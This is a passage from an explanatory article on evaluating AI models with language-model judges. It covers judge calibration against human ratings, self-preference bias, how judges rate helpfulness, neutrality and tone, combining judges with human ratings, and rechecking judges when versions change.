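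| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

Consistency is enough for choosing the better of two versions. A clinic that required an average score of at least 4 would need absolute agreement, since GPT-4o could approve replies that the experts would reject. Subtracting 0.67 from every GPT-4o score wouldn't fully solve this. The figures imply that GPT-4o's averages rose by only about half a point for each one-point rise in the experts' averages, so weak models would still score too high.

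### New models and new users

A judge's error can differ between the models it scores, so each may need a different correction. Suppose a judge overrates model A by 0.7 points and model B by 0.4. An evaluator who measured the error only on A and subtracts 0.7 from both scores will make B look 0.3 points worse than it is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that even moderate differences of this kind can seriously distort results, and that they distort comparisons between models more than single scores.

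One cause is that some judges favour their own answers. This is hard to measure, because a model that gives itself high marks may really have written better answers, and a judge that rates its own answers above the human score may be generous to everyone. *Play Favorites* deals with both problems. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers on six qualities, and three trained people rated each answer too. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, the researchers fitted this formula:

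judge's score = baseline + b × human score + s + f

The baseline accounts for how generous or strict the judge is, and b measures how closely its scores follow human ratings. The term s applies only to the judge's own answers, and f applies only to answers from other models in its family. If people rate two answers equally and the judge scores its own higher, s is positive.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but most average scores fell between 0.9 and 1, so a bias of around 0.02 could decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first. The method may mistake a judge's preference for a certain style for self-preference, although the main results held when scores from other companies' models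 replaced the human ratings.

These judges are old, but newer work on political even-handedness shows that the bias can be large. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a judge from Cohere rated its own replies 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than two other judges did. Gemini's bias was −0.45 points. These results support the objection to companies grading their own models, but they also show that evaluators have to measure the bias instead of assuming it.

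A language model that matches one group of raters may not match another. In HUMAINE, younger and older people ranked the same models differently, and a judge that gives one set of scores can't match both. The models used as judges in JUDGE-BENCH agreed better with ordinary raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that ordinary raters may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, but they call this speculative.

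The argument therefore supports using a judge to get more out of a human evaluation, provided that people keep rating some answers from each new model. It does not justify checking a judge once and then dismissing the raters.

### Helpfulness, neutrality and tone as targets

No study has compared language model judges on helpfulness, neutrality and tone using the same answers and raters, and the existing studies use different measures. Those studies do suggest that judges make different errors on each quality.

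Language model judges match human ratings of helpfulness moderately well. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) collected three human ratings for each of 198 answers and found that the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the average human rating for helpfulness, compared with 0.56 for how technical the answers were. The judge agreed with the average better than the raters agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it rates better than a person, because averaging removes much of the noise from human ratings. A fair comparison would correlate both the judge's scores and one person's scores with the average of the other raters.

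For neutrality, model judges are better at identifying the direction of a slant than at locating the centre. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three judges correlated at 0.63 with that of three volunteers on 100 answers, even though the researchers had picked the condition on which the judges agreed least. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges an answer written to lean left, one written to lean right and one meant to be balanced. The average scores were 50 for the left-leaning answer, −62 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. Although the judges agreed closely with each other, they placed the balanced answer noticeably to the left of zero. No human readers checked that answer, so it may really have leaned left.

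Misjudging where the centre of the scale lies matters more for neutrality than for helpfulness, because the best neutrality score is in the middle. This error also varies from judge to judge. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), every judge found more bias in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, than in Wikipedia, but the judges differed widely in how often they called an article neutral. This fits the finding that models' ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings.

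For tone, language model judges do well when they only have to say which of two answers has more of a trait. In *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers compared 101 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers on ten traits, such as politeness and confidence. When Gemini 2.5 Flash and the humans both thought a trait distinguished the answers, they picked the same answer 88% of the time on average, as often as the two humans agreed with each other. Judging whether a trait applied at all was harder, and the humans' kappa on that question was only 0.09 for politeness.

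The finding can still depend on which model is the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o barely differed in casual language (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1), but with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 was rated much more casual (0.63). Neither judge comes from OpenAI, so self-preference can't be the reason. An evaluator who wants to describe a model's tone should use judges from at least two companies and ask people to settle any large disagreement.

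### Using judges together with human ratings

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out what a judge should look for from a description of the task and about 80 human ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or down. A language model proposes criteria, and the system adds relevant measures from a bank of 48 existing ones. It scores the rated answers on every candidate measure, then uses regression to select and weight the five that best predict the human ratings. The developer can read the result, which might show that users of a travel planner care most about realistic timings.

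How much AutoMetrics improves on an ordinary judge depends on the task. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, it raised the rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) from 0.27 to 0.38 for product descriptions, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 for the helpfulness of chatbot answers. A tau of 0.34 means that about two-thirds of pairs are in the same order as in the human ratings. With GPT-4o-mini and a small set of travel plans, AutoMetrics did worse than the ordinary judge (−0.03 against 0.20), though both figures are very uncertain. The criteria also suit the model that helped create them, so developers have to refit them when they change the judge.

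Feedback Forensics leaves the verdict to people and uses a judge to describe what they chose. Human votes show which answer won, and the judge records which answer was longer, more polite or more confident. The toolkit then measures how strongly each trait goes with winning:

strength = kappa × share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the answers

In 10,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2024, the traits most associated with winning were structured formatting (0.17), length (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Concise answers tended to lose (−0.09). These are only correlations, and the language model judge's labels for factual correctness are doubtful, since they matched the human labels on only 64% of the pairs where both marked a difference. Comparing two versions of Llama 4 Maverick with the same method showed that the one Meta submitted to Arena gave longer answers than the public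 one in nearly every pair, and that its answers were more enthusiastic.

The same method, applied to another set of 10,000 pairs, put the influence of length at 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for other people and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Structured formatting also influenced GPT-4 Turbo more than it influenced the human raters. A developer who replaced experts with this judge would be pushed towards longer, more heavily formatted answers.

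Evaluators can also use people to correct a judge's average:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + (human average − judge's average on the answers people rated)

Suppose a language model rates 5,000 answers and its scores average 4.5. People also rate 200 of those answers, chosen at random, and their scores average 3.9, while the model's average 4.55 on the same 200. Subtracting the difference of 0.65 from 4.5 gives a corrected average of 3.85. This removes the model's upward bias, but may save less money than it seems to. If the model's scores correlate with human ratings at r, even the best-weighted version of the correction reduces the number of human ratings needed by a share of at most r², which is 18% at a correlation of 0.42 and 64% at 0.8.

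### Checking a judge before relying on it

Suppose the company with the condescending assistant wants a model judge to monitor each update. The company first decides how it will use the scores. The judge needs to rank versions as users do if the company is choosing between them, but its scores need to be accurate if the company is setting a minimum standard. The company also decides how much error it can accept before it sees any results.

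The company then takes 200 conversations from each version, including enough bad ones to test whether the judge can detect them. Three people from its user base rate each conversation for respect, from 1 to 5, without knowing which version produced it. The judge gets the same question and scale, and scores some conversations twice to show how much its ratings vary. It should come from a different company than the assistant's model. The researchers also give it a few pairs of conversations that differ in one way, such as the same advice with and without a patronising remark, or with and without padding. Only the remark should change the score.

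The invented results are:

| | Current version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average human rating | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Judge's average | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Judge's average minus human average | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The judge ranks the versions correctly, but its scores drop only a third as much as the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores therefore differs by 0.2 points between the versions. If the judge typically misses the human score by 0.8 points on a single conversation, that difference has a margin of error of about 0.16, so it is probably real. The company has to correct each version's scores separately, and should test the correction on conversations it didn't use to calculate it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models in a similar way and found a difference of 0.18 points, which could have been chance.

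The company should repeat the check whenever the judge, its prompt or the rubric changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items, and acting on what has changed:

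| Change on the fixed items | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| Most items now get the same score | Don't use the new version |
| The order changes by more than it does when one version repeats the task | Score everything again with the new version |
| Scores rise or fall but the order stays the same | Recalibrate the scores |

The fixed items should resemble the real ones. The new Gemma looked clearly stricter than the old one on items built for the test, but on ordinary proposals the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

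Providers can also change a model without notice, so the company should run the fixed set on a schedule. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that because the items and their human ratings never change, any change in the judge's scores on them means the judge has changed. The fixed set can't show how the judge will score a new assistant, so the company needs new human ratings whenever it adds a model from another developer, retrains its own in a new style, or reaches users with a different language or needs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends testing the old correction on each new system and, if it fails, either recalibrating or not reporting absolute scores.
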